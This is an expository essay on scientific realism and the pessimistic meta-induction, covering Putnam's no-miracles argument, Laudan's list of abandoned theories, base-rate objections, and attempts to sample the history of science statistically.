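# Structural realism and the pessimistic meta-induction: whether structure or ontology survives when theories and learners change

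## Why does the success of science seem to show that its theories are true?

Scientific realism is the view that successful, mature scientific theories are at least approximately true, including their claims about things nobody can observe. The dispute over it goes back to the beginnings of modern science, when Cardinal Bellarmine held that Copernicus had found a useful device for calculating where the planets appear in the sky, while Galileo held that the planets really do go round the Sun. The best-known argument for realism appeals to the success of science. The best-known argument against it is that scientists have given up many theories that were once successful. Structural realism tries to respect both arguments. It holds that successful theories get the pattern of relations in the world right even where they are wrong about the things related.

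### What a realist believes about the electron

Nobody has ever seen an electron. Physicists see the trail of droplets that a charged particle leaves in the vapour of a cloud chamber, or the moving needle of a galvanometer, which detects electric current. They explain both by electrons. Philosophers call a thing observable if a person could perceive it with the unaided senses in good conditions, and unobservable otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* lists planets and platypuses as observable, and proteins and protons as unobservable. Scientists use "observable" more broadly, for anything an instrument can detect. There are borderline cases, though the electron is not one of them. Boyd (1983) points out in *On the Current Status of the Issue of Scientific Realism* that a sceptic can accept borderline cases provided some cases are clear.

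A realist about electrons holds that they exist regardless of what anyone thinks. On this view, the sentence "electrons carry negative charge" means what it appears to mean, and physicists have enough evidence to know that it is true. A theory's ontology is the kinds of things that exist if the theory is true, so the ontology of present physics includes electrons. The ontology of nineteenth-century optics included the luminiferous ether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves as air carries sound.

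Reference is the relation between a term and the real thing it picks out, and a term fails to refer if there is no such thing. When a theory changes, it can be unclear whether its old terms referred to anything. In Niels Bohr's early model of the atom, for example, electrons travel round the nucleus on fixed orbits, and nothing in nature does exactly that. Paul Feyerabend, a critic of the idea that science accumulates knowledge, treated a theory's description of a thing as a definition of it, so that a term with a false description picks out nothing. Hilary Putnam (1975), in *What Is "Realism"?*, answered with the Principle of Benefit of the Doubt. There are particles with the charge and mass that Bohr described, and their flow is the current in a wire, as Bohr thought. A reasonable interpreter therefore takes Bohr to have been talking about those particles and to have been wrong about some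 of their properties. Bohr read himself this way, since he kept using the word "electron" without comment when he helped to develop quantum mechanics. Putnam did not extend the principle to phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed burning bodies give off, because nothing in later chemistry fits the description closely enough.

Successful reference alone is a small achievement. In *The 'Miracle Argument' For Scientific Realism*, Musgrave imagines someone who believes in hobgoblins but has no beliefs about what they do or what they are like. This belief explains nothing, even if hobgoblins exist. A theory that posits electrons can be true only if "electron" refers, but the term can refer even if most of the theory is false.

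Realists rarely claim that a theory is true without qualification, and "approximately true" has proved hard to define. Karl Popper tried to rank theories by comparing their true and false consequences. In 1974 David Miller and Pavel Tichý each proved that Popper's definition cannot rank two false theories, because it allows one theory to be closer to the truth than another only if the closer theory is wholly true. Musgrave proposes a simpler account, in which calling "it is 4 o'clock" approximately true means calling "it is 4 o'clock, give or take five minutes" true.

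In physics the usual way to give the idea content is through a limiting case, a set of equations that a newer set approaches as some quantity tends to a limit. Newtonian mechanics gives an electron of mass m and speed v the momentum mv, while special relativity gives it mv / √(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light. As v becomes small compared with c, the square root approaches 1, so the second formula approaches the first. The two differ by about half a per cent at a tenth of the speed of light, but at nine tenths the relativistic value is more than double the Newtonian one. Newton's formula is therefore false as a general law, but a realist can believe the true claim that momentum is very nearly mv at low speeds.

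### The no-miracles argument

The argument takes its name from Putnam's remark, published in 1975, that the success of science would be a miracle on any view except realism. In *What Is "Realism"?* he made the point using an "electron calculus", meaning the mathematics of electron theory treated purely as a way of making predictions. The argument, with its premises listed separately, is as follows.

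1. Calculations that use the word "electron" correctly predict what people observe.
2. If electrons exist, and the theory is a partly correct account of how they behave, this success has a natural explanation.
3. If there are no electrons, the success has no explanation and amounts to a miracle.
4. It is reasonable to accept a good explanation of a fact when the alternative is to treat the fact as a miracle.
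5. So it is reasonable to believe that electrons exist and that the theory is at least partly true of them.

Putnam leaves the fourth step unstated. It is an inference to the best explanation, like concluding that there is a mouse after hearing scratching in the wall and repeatedly losing cheese. Musgrave insists that being the best available explanation does not show that a hypothesis is true, or even probably true, only that it is reasonable to believe for now. Believing in the mouse was reasonable even if there turns out to be none. On this reading, a single overturned theory does little harm to the argument. A long run of them would be more serious, because it would cast doubt on the fourth step itself.

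An older version of the argument makes no claim about theories. Lyons, in *Scientific Realism*, traces it to J. J. C. Smart, who wrote in 1963 that if electrons exist, galvanometers and cloud chambers behave just as we should expect, and that if they don't, this behaviour would be a cosmic coincidence. Smart was explaining how these instruments behave, whereas Putnam was explaining why scientific theories work, which he attributed to their being roughly true and their terms referring.

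Lyons attacks the second step of that higher-level argument. A true theory of the electron predicts nothing about a cloud chamber until someone adds assumptions about the vapour, the magnetic field and the instrument, and a false assumption can ruin the prediction even if the theory is true. Truth alone, then, does not make success likely. A realist can reply that the success supports the theory together with its auxiliary assumptions, though that combination is a less tidy thing to believe in. Frost-Arnold, in *The No-Miracles Argument for Realism*, attacks the fourth step. Scientists do not normally accept an explanation that yields no new predictions and brings no separate facts together, such as the claim that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. He argues that "our successful theories are approximately true" is an explanation of this kind. The objection has most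 force against philosophers like Putnam and Boyd, who wanted to defend realism by the methods of science itself. It has much less force against Smart's version, since the hypothesis that there are electrons has produced many new predictions.

### Why the predictions have to be novel

Some predictive success is unsurprising. In Musgrave's example, a scientist guesses that one quantity, P, depends linearly on another, Q, so that P = aQ + b. She measures P as 3 when Q is 0, which gives b = 3, and as 10 when Q is 1, which gives a = 7. Her theory, P = 7Q + 3, now "predicts" both measurements perfectly. Neither a miracle nor the truth of the theory is needed to explain this, because she used those measurements to set a and b. If she then sets Q to 5 and finds that P is 38, as the formula requires, her success begins to call for an explanation, because the result could easily have been different.

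A novel prediction is a correct prediction of a kind of phenomenon that the theory's builders did not use in building it. Even a fact known for centuries can be novel for a theory if the theory's author did not use it. The third point on the scientist's line is a weak example because it is one more reading of the same two quantities. A strong example began in 1928, when Paul Dirac wrote down an equation for the electron that satisfied both quantum mechanics and special relativity. The equation had extra solutions that were not needed to explain any experiment, and by 1931 Dirac had taken them to indicate a particle with the electron's mass and the opposite charge. Carl Anderson found the track of such a particle, the positron, in a cloud chamber in 1932.

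Restricting the argument to novel success also protects it from a rival explanation. Bas van Fraassen, an influential critic of realism, compared theories to organisms in a struggle for survival. Scientists throw out theories that make false predictions, so the theories still in use are successful ones. According to Lyons, Musgrave replied that selection explains why scientists hold successful theories in general, but not why a particular theory succeeds, least of all at something it was not selected for. This is a good reply, and most realists have since rested their case on novel success. Doing so excludes many useful theories, whose successes came mostly from fitting known results.

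### Two ways to refuse the conclusion

Instrumentalism is the view that theories are tools for predicting and organising observations. The logical positivists, whose movement began in Vienna and Berlin in the 1910s and 1920s, developed its strictest form. They held that a statement about electrons, read literally, was neither true nor false, and that the word "electron" had meaning only through its links to things people can observe, such as a white streak in a cloud chamber. Rudolf Carnap spent about two decades trying to spell out those links. His first plan failed, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism*, because physicists keep finding new ways to detect electrons, so no finite list of observations gives the meaning of the word. Instrumentalists also have no explanation for why theories work so well on tasks nobody designed them for,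 which was Putnam's complaint.

Van Fraassen's constructive empiricism gives up the doubtful theory of meaning. On this view, "electron" is meant to name a tiny particle, and the claim that electrons exist is true or false like any other. But the aim of science is empirical adequacy, which a theory has if everything it implies about observable things is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* explains that accepting a theory then means believing only that it is empirically adequate, so one may use electron theory every day in the laboratory and remain agnostic about electrons. Boyd, himself a realist, calls one argument for this position simple and very powerful. For any theory, one can construct others that make the same observable predictions but contradict it about the unobservable, so no observation could favour one over the rest. Musgrave answers that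 they can still differ as explanations. "It is raining" explains the wet streets, whereas "everything looks as if it were raining" does not. Van Fraassen can grant this and ask why a better explanation should be any likelier to be true. He adds that a demand to explain every regularity by something deeper would never end. The two sides fundamentally disagree about whether explaining something well counts as evidence, and the success of electron theory cannot settle that.

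### Convergent realism

The realism that Putnam and Boyd defended in the 1970s also included a claim about how theories succeed one another. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), the philosopher Larry Laudan gave this view its current name, convergent realism, and set out its claims in order to attack them. It holds that theories in the mature sciences are typically approximately true, that their central terms refer to real things, and that later theories are closer to the truth than earlier ones about the same subject. On this view, a new theory keeps the relations and apparent referents of the old one, which becomes a limiting case of it, and should explain why the old one worked as well as it did.

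Putnam's evidence, much of it borrowed from an unpublished essay by Boyd, was the way scientists look for new theories. There are many ways to preserve an old theory's correct predictions, but physicists usually look for a theory from which the old laws follow in some limit. This is often the hardest way, yet it has led to major discoveries, among which Putnam counts the positron. The policy makes sense if the old laws are roughly true and their terms refer, because a replacement that contradicted them everywhere would have little chance of being true. It is hard to see why the policy would lead to discoveries if the old theory was only a calculating device that happened to work.

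Convergent realism combines the idea that old theories survive as limiting cases of new ones with the idea that their terms keep the same reference. The first concerns equations and the second concerns the things they describe, so one can show that an old formula follows from a new one without showing that both describe the same objects. Both ideas hold for the electron, because the old momentum formula still works at low speeds and Bohr's electrons are, near enough, the particles we call electrons today. In *Realism and Reason*, Putnam went further and treated the first idea as the reason for the second, so that old terms can usually keep their reference because the old theories survive as limiting cases.

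Putnam considered what would follow if physicists came to accept a theory in which electrons, like phlogiston, do not exist, and if the same thing happened to the unobservable things of every generation. We would naturally conclude that today's theoretical terms do not refer either, and he thought it essential to block that conclusion. Past theories already raise this worry. Dirac interpreted his equation by supposing that apparently empty space is full of electrons with negative energy, and that a positron is a hole in this invisible sea. Physicists found the positron and later dropped the sea. Lyons includes Dirac's theory in a long list of theories that made novel predictions and are false by current scientific standards, and Laudan had already listed successful theories whose central terms, he argued, refer to nothing. Anyone who treats success as the evidence that electrons exist must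 therefore account for the theories that had such success and that scientists now think false.

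## What did Laudan's argument from past theories show?

Putnam and Boyd presented realism as an empirical hypothesis that the success of science confirms. Laudan welcomed the idea and pointed out that such a hypothesis can also be refuted. His 1981 paper tries to refute it using the historical record. He breaks convergent realism into five theses, conceding that probably no single realist holds them all. The first four concern approximate truth and progress towards it (R1), reference (R2), the survival of old theories as limiting cases of new ones (R3), and how new theories explain the success of old ones (R4). R5 adds that these four theses best explain the success of science, and that this success therefore confirms them.

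R5 is the no-miracles argument applied to the realist claims as a whole. It works only if truth and reference lead to success and success is good evidence of truth and reference.

### Reference without success

If reference explains success, theories whose terms refer should usually succeed. Laudan describes three theories that failed for long periods even though their terms referred by Putnam's own charitable standard. Eighteenth-century chemists had so little success with atomic theory that most of them abandoned it and worked with elective affinities, the observed tendencies of substances to combine with one another. In the nineteenth century, William Prout held that the atoms of heavier elements consist of hydrogen atoms. Atomic weights should then be whole-number multiples of hydrogen's, but chlorine's was measured at about 35.5. Nobody knew at the time that natural chlorine is a mixture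 of atoms with weights near 35 and 37. Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents move sideways across the Earth was, by Laudan's account, strikingly unsuccessful for some thirty years, until geologists accepted a heavily modified version in the 1960s.

Musgrave's hobgoblin example illustrates that reference alone guarantees very little. Weakening the claim to say that referring theories usually succeed does not help, because atomism alone went through some two thousand years of unsuccessful versions. A realist can accept all this and say that reference explains success only as a part of truth. Laudan replies that the realist must then rely entirely on approximate truth to explain success.

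### Success without reference

In the 1830s and 1840s, physicists and chemists explained many phenomena with invisible fluids, many of which they called ethers. An electrical fluid on the surface of bodies explained why opposite charges attract and how a Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge, works. The optical ether explained reflection, interference and polarisation, and Augustin Fresnel's theory of it predicted a bright spot at the centre of a disc's shadow, which experimenters then found. Laudan judges that these theories were more successful than the atomic theories of the same period, although current science accepts atoms and rejects the ethers.

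He then lists twelve theories that were once successful and whose central terms, he says, we now believe to refer to nothing.

| Theory | What it posited |
|---|---|
| Crystalline spheres | Solid transparent spheres that carry the planets round |
| Humoral medicine | Four bodily fluids whose balance is health |
| Effluvial theory of static electricity | A fine material that rubbed bodies give off and that draws light objects to them |
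| Catastrophist geology | A worldwide flood, identified with Noah's |
| Phlogiston theory | A substance that burning bodies give off |
| Caloric theory | A fluid that flows from hot bodies to cold ones |
| Vibratory theory of heat | Heat as a vibration, in some versions of an ether |
| Vital force theories | A force found only in living things |
| Electromagnetic ether | A medium whose states are electric and magnetic fields |
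| Optical ether | A medium that carries light waves |
| Circular inertia | A natural tendency of undisturbed bodies to keep moving in circles |
| Spontaneous generation | A process by which living things arise from lifeless matter |

Laudan only names these theories, without saying what each predicted. Some are less clear-cut examples than others, since physicists today also take heat, for instance, to be a kind of motion. He guesses, without giving a count, that for every successful theory whose terms refer, one could find half a dozen successful theories whose terms do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* raises the questions of where this ratio comes from and how to decide what counts as one theory.

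The list also depends on how terms get their reference. On a causal theory of reference, a term picks out whatever caused the phenomena that led people to introduce it. C. L. Hardin and Alexander Rosenberg defended realism this way in 1982, arguing that "ether" refers to whatever produces optical effects. Laudan objected that this makes reference trivial, since every phenomenon has some cause. Cummiskey (1992), in *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism*, defends realism but agrees with Laudan here, because a purely causal theory would make "phlogiston" refer to oxygen. Cummiskey proposes that scientists introduce a new term with a guiding metaphor, and that the term refers only if they later find something roughly like what the metaphor implies.

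How close the likeness must be is a matter of judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) repeats the philosopher Howard Stein's observation that the ether has more in common with the modern electromagnetic field than today's atoms have with the indivisible particles of antiquity. If "atom" has referred all along, it is hard to see why "ether" never did. Realists can shorten Laudan's list by accepting such a loose likeness, but they then learn less about the world from the fact that a term refers.

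Realists might instead make the weaker claim that a theory's success shows only that some of its central terms refer. Laudan thinks this concedes too much. Boyd had held that evidence for a theory supports all of it, including its claims about unobservable things. If evidence supports only some parts, the theory's deepest claims may lack support. There would also be no reason to follow Putnam's policy of keeping the old referents, since nobody would know which old terms had referred. Selective realists later adopted the weaker claim and tried to identify which parts of a theory deserve belief.

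### Approximate truth and success

A wholly true theory has only true consequences, so its success would be no surprise. Realists claim only approximate truth, and Laudan points out that approximate truth does not guarantee success. Suppose, following Popper, that a theory is approximately true if its true consequences far outnumber its false ones. Imagine a theory with nine hundred true consequences and a hundred false ones. If scientists have tested fifty of the thousand, all fifty could be false, and the theory would fail every test despite being approximately true. This would be extremely unlikely if the fifty were a random sample, but scientists test what their instruments can reach, and the definition does not ensure that those consequences are representative.

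Laudan's list of twelve theories counts against inferring approximate truth from success. A theory of genes could not be close to the truth if there were nothing like genes, and likewise an ether theory cannot be if there is no ether. Laudan also gives cases in which the central terms did refer to real things. Structural geology was a successful science between about 1920 and 1960, although most geologists denied that continents move sideways. He asks whether anyone would now call that denial almost true. A realist could say that those geologists were roughly right about much else, but without an agreed definition of approximate truth it is hard to tell whether that would make their theories approximately true.

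### What later theories keep

R3 matters most for structural realism because it is the thesis about continuity. Laudan sets a strict standard for it. An old theory is a limiting case of a new one only if the new theory assigns a value to every quantity in the old one, and the two sets of values agree, or nearly agree, under suitable conditions. Newton's momentum formula meets this standard at low speeds, since relativity also assigns values to mass, speed and momentum. (Some textbooks let the speed of light go to infinity instead of making the object's speed small, which Laudan calls suspicious because the speed of light is constant in relativity.) Nineteenth-century ether physics does not meet it, because it included claims about the ether's density and compressibility, and relativity contains no such quantities.

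Laudan gives many other examples. Copernican astronomy dropped Ptolemy's equant, the off-centre point from which a planet would seem to move at a constant rate. Darwin's hypothesis of pangenesis held that particles from all over the body collect in the reproductive cells, and modern genetics does not contain it even as a limiting case. Laudan also doubts that scientists generally try to preserve old mechanisms. To his knowledge, nobody criticised the wave theory of light for abandoning the mechanisms of the particle theory.

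Laudan grants that some of the old mathematical laws reappear in the new theory. In his view, a genuine realist cannot settle for this, because the realist called the ontology approximately true. Only "closet positivists" would be content with the equations. Structural realists accept his division between equations and ontology, but deny that someone who trusts only the equations must be a positivist.

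Laudan spends less time on R4. He argues that a new theory with more confirmed consequences than its predecessor is better, even if it does not explain the predecessor's success. He objects to R5 on two grounds, neither of them historical. First, critics of realism deny that true consequences show a theory to be true, so they will not accept that realism is true because it has a true consequence, the success of science. Second, realists usually want a scientific theory to make novel predictions before they believe it, but they devised realism to explain a success they already knew about, and Laudan could find no novel prediction that it had made.

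### Two arguments under one name

Philosophers use "pessimistic induction" and "pessimistic meta-induction" for two different arguments. One of them is a forecast about present science.

1. Many past theories were successful, yet by the lights of present science they are false and their central terms do not refer.
2. Present theories are not different in kind from those theories.
3. So present theories are probably false too, and many of their central terms probably do not refer.

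The counterexample argument makes no forecast.

1. A theory is approximately true only if its central terms refer.
2. Some theories made successful novel predictions although their central terms did not refer.
3. So some theories with novel success were not even approximately true.
4. Something other than approximate truth must explain the success of those theories.
5. The same thing might explain the success of present theories, so their success does not show that they are approximately true.

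The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes two arguments to Laudan's paper, an attack on the link between success and truth and a forecast that present theories are probably false. Ruhmkorff, in *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions*, credits Laudan with the attack and Putnam with the forecast. Laudan's text fits Ruhmkorff's reading better. The paper ends with eight numbered conclusions, none of which is that present theories are probably false. They include the claims that a theory's success does not warrant believing that most of its central terms refer, and that realists cannot explain the success of theories that were not approximately true. Laudan adds that he has not ruled out a realist theory of knowledge in principle. He comes closest to a forecast when he complains that realism would forbid future scientists to conclude that our central terms are as empty as "phlogiston".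 He may have gone further elsewhere, since Park (2016), in *Extensional Scientific Realism vs. Intensional Scientific Realism*, cites Laudan's 1977 book as one source of the induction.

The forecast awkwardly relies on present science to show that past theories were false, then concludes that present science is probably false too. Its defenders can avoid this problem by assuming, for the sake of argument, that most present theories are true. Most past theories must then be false, because they disagree with present ones. By induction, most present theories are also false, which contradicts the assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar form of the counterexample argument: if present theories are close to the truth, many successful past ones were not, so success is a poor sign of truth.

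A realist can weaken the forecast by showing that present theories rest on far better evidence than past ones, or that Laudan's examples are a biased sample. Neither reply answers the counterexample argument, which depends only on whether its own cases are sound. A single sound case refutes the claim that novel success always requires truth, but few realists claim so much. Exceptions damage Musgrave's more modest version of the no-miracles argument only if they are fairly common among theories with novel success. Laudan's six-to-one guess would therefore matter a good deal if someone could support it.

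### From the "bankruptcy of science" to Putnam

The forecast is much older than Laudan's paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Parisians publicly debated it in the 1890s. Leo Tolstoy wrote in 1893 that unless his own century was an exception, some of its science would one day look the way medieval scholasticism looked to his readers. Two years later the critic Ferdinand Brunetière declared science at least partly bankrupt. The physiologist Charles Richet replied with an induction of his own. In 1823 two scientists had been almost certain that nobody would ever isolate the colouring matter of blood, but forty years later chemists had isolated haemoglobin. Richet also made a more modest claim for science, saying that it describes phenomena and that scientists had never promised to reveal the inner nature of things.

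The best-known early statement of the induction came from the mathematician and physicist Henri Poincaré, in an address to a congress of physicists in 1900. He said that people outside science see theories abandoned one after another, "ruins accumulated on ruins", expect today's theories to fall in turn, and call this the bankruptcy of science. Poincaré thought their scepticism superficial. In *Science and Hypothesis* he wrote that theories "do not entirely perish", and that the true reality is to be found in what remains of them. In his view, what remains is the relations that the equations express, and structural realists give the same answer to the induction.

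Ludwig Boltzmann, a physicist who defended atoms against colleagues who wanted only equations, saw that if the record of abandoned hypotheses discredits atoms, it also discredits equations, unless the equations have survived changes of theory. Structural realists therefore need to show from the history of science that equations have survived. The Paris controversy faded after about 1910, when Jean Perrin's experiments on Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid, persuaded most of the doubters that atoms exist.

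Putnam revived the argument by worrying that today's terms might turn out to refer to nothing, like "phlogiston". In the 1978 version that Cummiskey quotes, he imagined that every term more than fifty years old had failed to refer. Mary Hesse had supplied the argument's second premise in 1976 with her principle of no privilege, which holds that our own theories are as liable to radical change as past ones were. In *Kilka uwag o tzw. pesymistycznej meta-indukcji*, Rodzeń credits the induction to Putnam and names Poincaré as a forerunner.

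### The restriction to mature sciences

Realists usually reply first that many of the twelve theories should never have counted. Putnam made his claims only about the mature sciences, and humoral medicine hardly belongs among them. Laudan anticipated this reply and thought it risked making realism true by definition. The realists he had in mind generally called a science mature when each new theory in it has the old one as a limiting case. That definition guarantees that mature sciences preserve their old theories. Władysław Krajewski, who used this definition, admitted this and claimed instead that every science becomes mature at some time. No observation could refute that claim, since a science that has not yet matured may still do so. Laudan also objected that realists had promised to explain why science in general succeeds, which would have to include the successes of immature sciences.

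John Worrall, who brought structural realism into the present debate in 1989, proposed that a science is mature once it contains theories that make novel predictions. This criterion avoids the circularity because historians can check it without first deciding whether a theory was true or whether its successor kept any of it. It also partly answers Laudan's other complaint, because success at fitting known facts needs no deep explanation. Astronomers who believed in crystalline spheres adjusted their circles to fit the recorded positions of the planets, much as Musgrave's scientist fitted her line to her first two measurements.

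Most of the twelve theories on Laudan's list fail Worrall's test of novel predictive success. The spheres, the humours, the electrical effluvia, the universal flood, vital forces, circular inertia and spontaneous generation succeeded mainly by explaining what people already knew, and the same is probably true of the vibratory theory of heat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names caloric and the optical ether as theories that remain. There is a strong case for keeping the electromagnetic ether too, since James Clerk Maxwell's theory implied that electromagnetic waves exist, and Heinrich Hertz produced them in his laboratory in the 1880s. Phlogiston is harder to place, but Lyons and Peter Vickers both count it among the false theories that made novel predictions.

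Cutting Laudan's twelve examples to three or four weakens the forecast more than the counterexample argument, though critics have since found new examples that are harder to exclude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reprints thirteen from Lyons and twenty from Vickers, with some overlap. Some are less of a problem for realists than others. Vickers's list includes the Titius–Bode law, an eighteenth-century rule that puts the planets beyond Mercury at distances of 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ from the Sun, with n = 0 for Venus and the Earth's distance as the unit. It gives 19.6 for n = 6, and astronomers later found Uranus at 19.2. For n = 7 it gives 38.8, but Neptune is at 30.1. A realist can attribute the Uranus result to luck, and the rule posits no unobservable entity anyway. Bohr's model of the atom is false but had novel success, correctly predicting spectral lines of ionised helium. However,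 its central term, "electron", refers by Putnam's standard, so the model is not evidence that a theory can succeed without reference.

The ethers are harder for realists to set aside. They were central to nineteenth-century mathematical physics, and Putnam himself had written that physics counts as a mature science if any science does.

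## Do past failures make present theories likely to fail?

Pessimists treat the theories that scientists have given up as a sample and infer from it that present theories will also turn out false. Since 2001, several philosophers have asked whether this inference meets ordinary statistical standards, even if Laudan got all his history right.

### How common are true theories?

Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, argued that past failures do not make present theories likely to fail. His objection depends on the base rate of truth, which is the share of true theories among all the theories that scientists put forward, including those that fail.

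If 40 of 100 theories are true, and all 40 succeed along with 5 per cent of the 60 false ones, then 40 of the 43 successful theories are true, or 93 per cent. If only two of the 100 are true and the success rates stay the same, about five of the 98 false theories succeed, so only about 29 per cent of the successful theories are true. In general, if every true theory succeeds, the share of successful theories that are true is b / (b + f(1 − b)), where b is the base rate of true theories and f is the rate at which false theories succeed. Both examples have the same f, 0.05, and differ only in b.

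A long list of false but successful theories is consistent with either world, since among 10,000 theories the first would contain 300 of them and the second 490. Even Laudan's guess of six false successes for every true one does not show that false theories succeed easily. If eight in every thousand past theories were true and false theories failed 95 per cent of the time, about 50 of the 992 false ones would still succeed, or roughly six for each true theory.

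Magnus and Callender's *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* (2004) compares a theory's success to a positive result on a medical test. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and the test detects every case but also gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of healthy people. About 51 people in 1,000 then test positive, and only one of them is ill. Most people, including physicians, guess a far higher number. Although the test is decent, most positive results are false because the disease is rare. In the same way, most successful theories of the past may have been false because true theories were rare then. Realists think true theories have become more common. To infer from past failures that present theories are likely to fail, a pessimist has to show that true theories are still about as rare as they ever were, which a list of past failures cannot do.

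The same arithmetic weakens the no-miracles argument. In both imaginary worlds a true theory is sure to succeed and a false one has a 5 per cent chance, so a realist in either world could call the success of a false theory a near-miracle. But in the second world, a realist who believed every successful theory would be wrong about 71 per cent of them. Magnus and Callender argue that anyone who uses the no-miracles argument has to assume what it was supposed to prove, unless they have independent grounds for thinking that many of our theories are true, in which case they don't need the argument. Counting only the theories that mature sciences have adopted does not help, because scientists adopt theories largely for their success, so nearly all of those theories would be successful whether they were true or not.

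Defenders of the no-miracles argument deny that it commits the base-rate fallacy. *The ‘No Miracles Argument’ Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) restricts the argument to a small group of "well-established" theories. *The No-Miracles Argument Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Neglect Fallacy* (2022) argues that people commit the fallacy only when they have access to the base rate, which nobody has in this case. On the second reply, realists avoid the fallacy but cannot tell how probable a successful theory is.

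*How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory* (Nyström 2025) examines a more constructive reply, which Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann offered in 2018. Their reply takes into account how often theories in a field succeed. In the first imaginary world 43 theories in 100 succeed, and in the second about seven do. If s is this success rate, then the base rate is b = (s − f) / (1 − f), which is 40 per cent in the first world and 2 per cent in the second. So it may be possible to estimate the base rate, but this requires counting failures as well as successes. Lewis remarked that nobody had attempted such a survey, and Magnus and Callender doubt that there is a neutral way to do it. It is unclear, for example, how many theories of Newtonian mechanics there have been. The calculation also needs a value for f, which Laudan's cases put in doubt.

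Magnus and Callender say that structural realism loses its rationale if both arguments are fallacious. Worrall rejects this in *Miracles, Pessimism and Scientific Realism* because he had never offered the arguments as calculations of probability. In 1989 he had suggested calling them "considerations" for and against realism. His reply is fair up to a point, but a consideration without numbers cannot support a forecast either.

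### Fields that change and fields that do not

In 2002 Marc Lange raised a different objection, which he called the turnover fallacy. Suppose that science has 100 fields and that each accepts one theory at a time. If every field has replaced its theory three times, scientists have discarded 300 of 400 theories. Fahrbach uses these numbers in *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science* to illustrate the induction at its strongest, since it would be reasonable to expect more replacements in most fields. But scientists would also have discarded 300 of 400 theories if ten fields had discarded 30 each and the other 90 had kept their first theory. In that case, 90 per cent of present theories would belong to fields that had never replaced one.

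This suggests making separate forecasts for separate fields. Ruhmkorff thinks pessimistic inductions can succeed only in this form, if at all, and takes medical research as the test case. Fahrbach describes John Ioannidis's study of 49 clinical papers that reported a treatment worked and were each cited more than 1,000 times. Later trials of at least comparable size and quality contradicted 16 per cent of them and found weaker effects in another 16 per cent. One finding that did not hold up was that hormone pills protect women from heart disease after the menopause. A doctor reading a new paper of this kind has good reason to think there is about a one-in-three chance that later trials will contradict it or find a weaker effect.

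That forecast works because someone counted both the papers that held up and those that did not, and because the next clinical trial will be much like the last. Theories of light are a poorer basis for a forecast because there have been only a handful of them, and the evidence for the latest is very different from the evidence Fresnel had.

### Attempts to draw a fair sample

Moti Mizrahi has tried to replace hand-picked examples with random ones. In his first attempt, in 2013, he drew 40 theories and 40 laws at random from an inventory of past science, as Norton (2026) reports in *Inductive Skepticism in Scientific Antirealism*. Scientists had abandoned six of the theories (15 per cent) and five of the laws (12.5 per cent).

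The philosopher K. Brad Wray called these results preliminary and asked for more. Mizrahi, in *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, responded by searching a dictionary of chemistry, a dictionary of physics and a companion to the history of modern science for the words "theory", "entity" and "posit". He drew 40 entries at random from the 1,046 the search returned. He classed 32 as accepted (including electrons, enzymes and isotopes), three as abandoned (the ether, absolute space and epigenesis) and five as debated (including superstrings). He then looked at journal articles from the early 1980s onwards that used the word "posit" or a variant of it. He found 32 current posits in fifty search results from the life sciences and 42 in fifty from physics. He compared these totals with the 12 theories on Laudan's list.

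The comparison with Laudan's list is worth little, since the length of a list depends on how long somebody kept looking. Mizrahi's random draw from reference books is better but still flawed. Dictionaries of science mainly explain the science of their own day, even if they have entries on phlogiston and caloric, and journal articles since 1980 do so even more. Some of the items, such as red blood cells and El Niño in the life-science list, are hardly what realists and their critics disagree about. Mizrahi also did not select for novel predictive success.

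A deeper difficulty is that such a sample counts a theory as sound if scientists have not abandoned it *yet*. A chemist who sampled the textbooks of 1800 would have counted caloric as accepted. Mizrahi replies that some posits have proved unusually durable. On his dates, phlogiston lasted from about 1703 to 1780 and caloric from about 1783 to 1850, whereas oxygen and molecules have been in use for more than two centuries. That is some evidence in their favour. But he notes in a footnote that the ether, understood broadly, goes back to Aristotle, so a posit can last two thousand years and still fail. Magnus and Callender point out that even a perfectly random sample of past theories comes only from the past. It is like pouring half the balls from an urn into a second urn and drawing only from the second. The draws are a guide to the first urn only if both urns have the same mixture.

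Mizrahi, in *Historical Inductions*, accuses Peter Vickers of cherry-picking his list of twenty false theories with novel successes and of ignoring evidence on the other side. This is a correct objection to using the list to predict that present theories will probably fail, because twenty failures mean little without a count of the theories that succeeded and survived. It has no force against using the cases as counterexamples, because deliberately looking for counterexamples is a legitimate way to refute a general claim.

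### The growth of science

Fahrbach's reply to the pessimist starts from the exponential growth of science. He measures scientific work by the number of journal articles, which has doubled every 15 to 22 years for three centuries. When output grows this way, the last n doublings contain 1 − 1/2ⁿ of all work ever done. With a doubling time of 20 years, the three doublings from 1950 to 2010 account for seven eighths of the total. Using cautious estimates of the number of articles, Fahrbach concludes that at least 80 per cent of all scientific work has been done since 1950, and at least 95 per cent since 1915.

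Scientists had given up every theory on Laudan's list by about 1915, during the first 5 per cent of all scientific work. The changes in the theory of light were over by the 1930s. Most of the history of science is recent if it is measured by work done instead of years, and Fahrbach finds hardly any cases in this recent period of scientists abandoning one of their most successful theories. His examples of stable theories include evolution, the germ theory of infectious disease and E = mc².

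He admits that he has no worked-out measure of a theory's success and that he assumes, rather than shows, that more articles mean better-tested theories. Some of his examples are also too easy. The claim that the Earth has had many ice ages concerns something a person could have seen, so its survival gives little support to realism about electrons.

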